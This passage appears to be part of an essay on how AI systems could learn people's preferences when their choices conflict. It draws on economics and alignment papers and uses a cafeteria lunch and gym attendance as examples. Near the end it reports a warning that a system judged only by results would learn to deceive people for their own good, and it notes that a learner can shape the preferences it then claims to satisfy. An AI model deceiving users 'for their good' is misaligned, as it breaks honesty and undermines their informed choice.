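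Bernheim and Rangel do allow a learner to discard some choices if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. The visitors know traffic comes from the right, so nobody would infer that they wanted to be hit. Likewise, if a tray hid the fruit and Joe thought it had run out, his choice of cake wouldn't count and the learner should serve fruit. The learner could find this out by asking him what was on the counter. But if Joe had noticed both and understood what they were, the learner would have no such reason to discard either choice.

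Another option is to ignore choices made step by step and count only those that settle the whole plan at once. For a present-biased person with an ordinary budget, the best plan is then the one she would choose at the outset. This comes close to the long-run standard if the first period is short. But someone still has to decide that her step-by-step choices don't count.

The gym member's advance choice and her choice on the evening conflict only when the effort is between $16.70 and $38. The two choices agree on about 25 days in 30. The gym is better on four of those days, and staying at home is better on the rest. The rule doesn't determine which option is better on the other five days, when she skips a visit she would have planned and so could most use advice.

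### Whether flawless reasoning would choose the fruit

If we treat one of Joe's choices as the mistake, we assume that he has a consistent preference which the mistake hides. Economists and philosophers call trying to recover that preference "preference purification". Infante and colleagues argue that this method relies on an imaginary "inner rational agent", who has consistent preferences but is trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

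Infante and colleagues test this idea by imagining SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise like Joe. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. To rank the two, he still has to decide how to weigh health against enjoyment, and they know of no argument that correct reasoning must always produce an answer. If it doesn't, he has no overall preference, but he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, as Joe does. Acting on that feeling would break no rule of reasoning. His self-control would help him resist the cake only if he had concluded that the fruit was better.

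If a rational person must be able to rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to make up a preference where Joe has none, perhaps arbitrarily. The learner might be unable to find out which preference he would make up, and it would be odd to say that Joe had held it all along.

It also doesn't help much to divide the mind into a fast, impulsive system and a slow, reflective one, as Kleinberg and colleagues did for people scrolling through a feed. Infante and colleagues point out that the slow system probably evolved later, to help the fast one with difficult problems. We have no reason to assume it could rank every option by itself.

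Some mistakes are much clearer. If two suppliers sell the same electricity, anyone who pays the higher price has made a mistake, because we can safely assume people prefer to pay less. A gym member who buys an $85 monthly contract when passes for the same visits would cost $42 may have made the same kind of mistake, unless the contract helps her to go. Skipping the gym on a tiring evening is more like choosing the cake, because she has to weigh effort against health and might not know how even if she reasoned perfectly.

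The argument shows that reasoning can fail to settle a choice, but not how often this happens. Infante and colleagues accept that a model with two conflicting systems may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. The smoker who regrets every cigarette is closer to that case than Joe is, since Joe may be happy with either lunch.

In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of the people they had criticised, and acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attacked. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On this account, purified preferences are a more coherent version of the preferences she has, so purification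 doesn't require an inner agent to produce them. But coherence alone wouldn't settle which of Joe's preferences counts, because always taking the cake is as coherent as always taking the fruit.

Infante and colleagues allow a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. A doctor who has inconsistent answers from a patient who is now unconscious may have to make them consistent to choose a treatment, and can do so without claiming to have discovered what the patient really wanted. A learner could use the figure of $38 for a gym visit in the same way, and would then have less reason to overrule the member when she disagreed.

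### Asking people what counts as a bias

Armstrong would have the learner rely on people's own judgements about which influences on a choice are biases, since people often agree. *Three anchorings* gives three cases in which one detail changes how much someone will pay for chocolates. The detail is a social security number in the first case, as described earlier, a rude seller in the second, and a disgusting taste in the third. Almost everyone would call the influence of the number a bias and the influence of the taste a preference. Armstrong expects people to disagree about the rude seller.

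Most people would probably say that a dish's place on the counter is more like the social security number than its taste. On that view, the effect of placement is a bias, but we still can't tell which of Joe's choices was biased. An experimenter can leave out the social security number and see what people pay without it, but a cafeteria always has to put some dish at the front of the counter, and even a written menu has to list one first.

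The learner could ask Joe which influences he wants to guide his choices. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong proposes that an influence should count as a bias only if the person would disown it at some level, and that preferences about preferences should override the preferences they concern. For example, someone may want her choices not to depend on options she doesn't take. But at dinner she takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy, and she would have chosen differently if the largest slice hadn't been there. On reflection she approves of this exception, so a higher-level preference overrides her general rule.

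This lets a learner distinguish between missed gym visits that look identical in the attendance record. A member may disown the urge to lie on the sofa but approve of staying at home to comfort a friend, and only the urge to lie on the sofa would count as a bias.

But she may also endorse standards that conflict. Perhaps she thinks she should keep her promises to herself, and also that she shouldn't turn her free evenings into a duty. Armstrong's proposal has no method for weighing such standards. Armstrong acknowledges a similar difficulty with procrastination, which a person might want to avoid, but not if doing so made her less imaginative.

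Asking someone which of their conflicting choices should count may only move the conflict up a level. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice between choices is also made in some setting and can conflict with the choice at the next level up, with no natural place to stop. Temptation adds a further problem, because Joe would have to decide before lunch, away from the cake, whether his advance choice or his choice at the counter should count. Relying on his answer would assume that people judge better away from temptation, which is the point in dispute.

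The learner could also influence the answer by how it asks. Armstrong suggests inferring preferences from behaviour the learner could not have affected, such as what the person did last year. This would stop the learner from shaping its own evidence, but Joe's choices last year still depended on how someone else had arranged the counter.

### Standards for the role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target. People construct them from their values and reasons, so preferences can be incomplete, vary with the context and change over time. A learner that looks for the one preference behind Joe's two lunches may be looking for something that doesn't exist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold each system to standards that suit its role. They think developers already do this to some extent, because chatbot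 raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally want it.

On this view, different systems could treat Joe differently and all be right. A diet app he had signed up for should put the fruit first. A general assistant should be more reserved. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant admits that it may not know what someone wants. When two options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice instead of pretending to know which is better. It could tell Joe that he tends to take whatever is at the front, then ask what he would like.

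An AI assistant could show a gym member her attendance record and ask what she wants it to do on evenings when she is tired. If she says she values her health and wants encouragement, it could remind her of this when she asks for an excuse to stay home. A coach she had hired to push her could reasonably press harder.

This works less well when the system can't stay neutral. Something has to go at the front of the counter, and if the learner alternates, Joe gets cake half the time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think a learned reward function can be adequate for narrow decisions such as buying groceries, where people usually know how to trade one value against another. Choosing lunch is about as narrow, yet Joe's trade-off changes with the layout.

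Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, also reject preferences as the target, but object that people with bad values could use such negotiations to get those values endorsed. They instead propose a fixed minimum, which requires a system to solve the user's problem competently while remaining accurate, honest and lawful. People could still make different trade-offs within those limits, so the minimum wouldn't settle whether Joe should have cake or fruit.

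Requiring a learner always to be honest would, however, limit how it may influence Joe. Kazeev and Phan warn that a system judged only by results would learn to deceive people for their own good, for instance by exaggerating someone's prospects to keep her training for a marathon. An honest learner couldn't falsely tell Joe that the cake had sold out, or the gym member that a friend was waiting there.

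Other recent work builds on the idea that preferences are not the final target. *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests that standards for a role may sometimes override preferences, which again raises the question of when a system may overrule someone. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that training on people's ratings fixes the standard at the time developers collect the data, even though users and the world keep changing.

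*Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a problem for any learner that both observes people and influences them. If people form their preferences partly through using a system, the system may have shaped those preferences, so satisfying them doesn't show that it respected the people who hold them. A learner that puts cake at the front every day will see Joe choose cake every day, and may conclude that it was right to think he wants cake. If it had started with fruit, it would have become just as confident that he wanted fruit.
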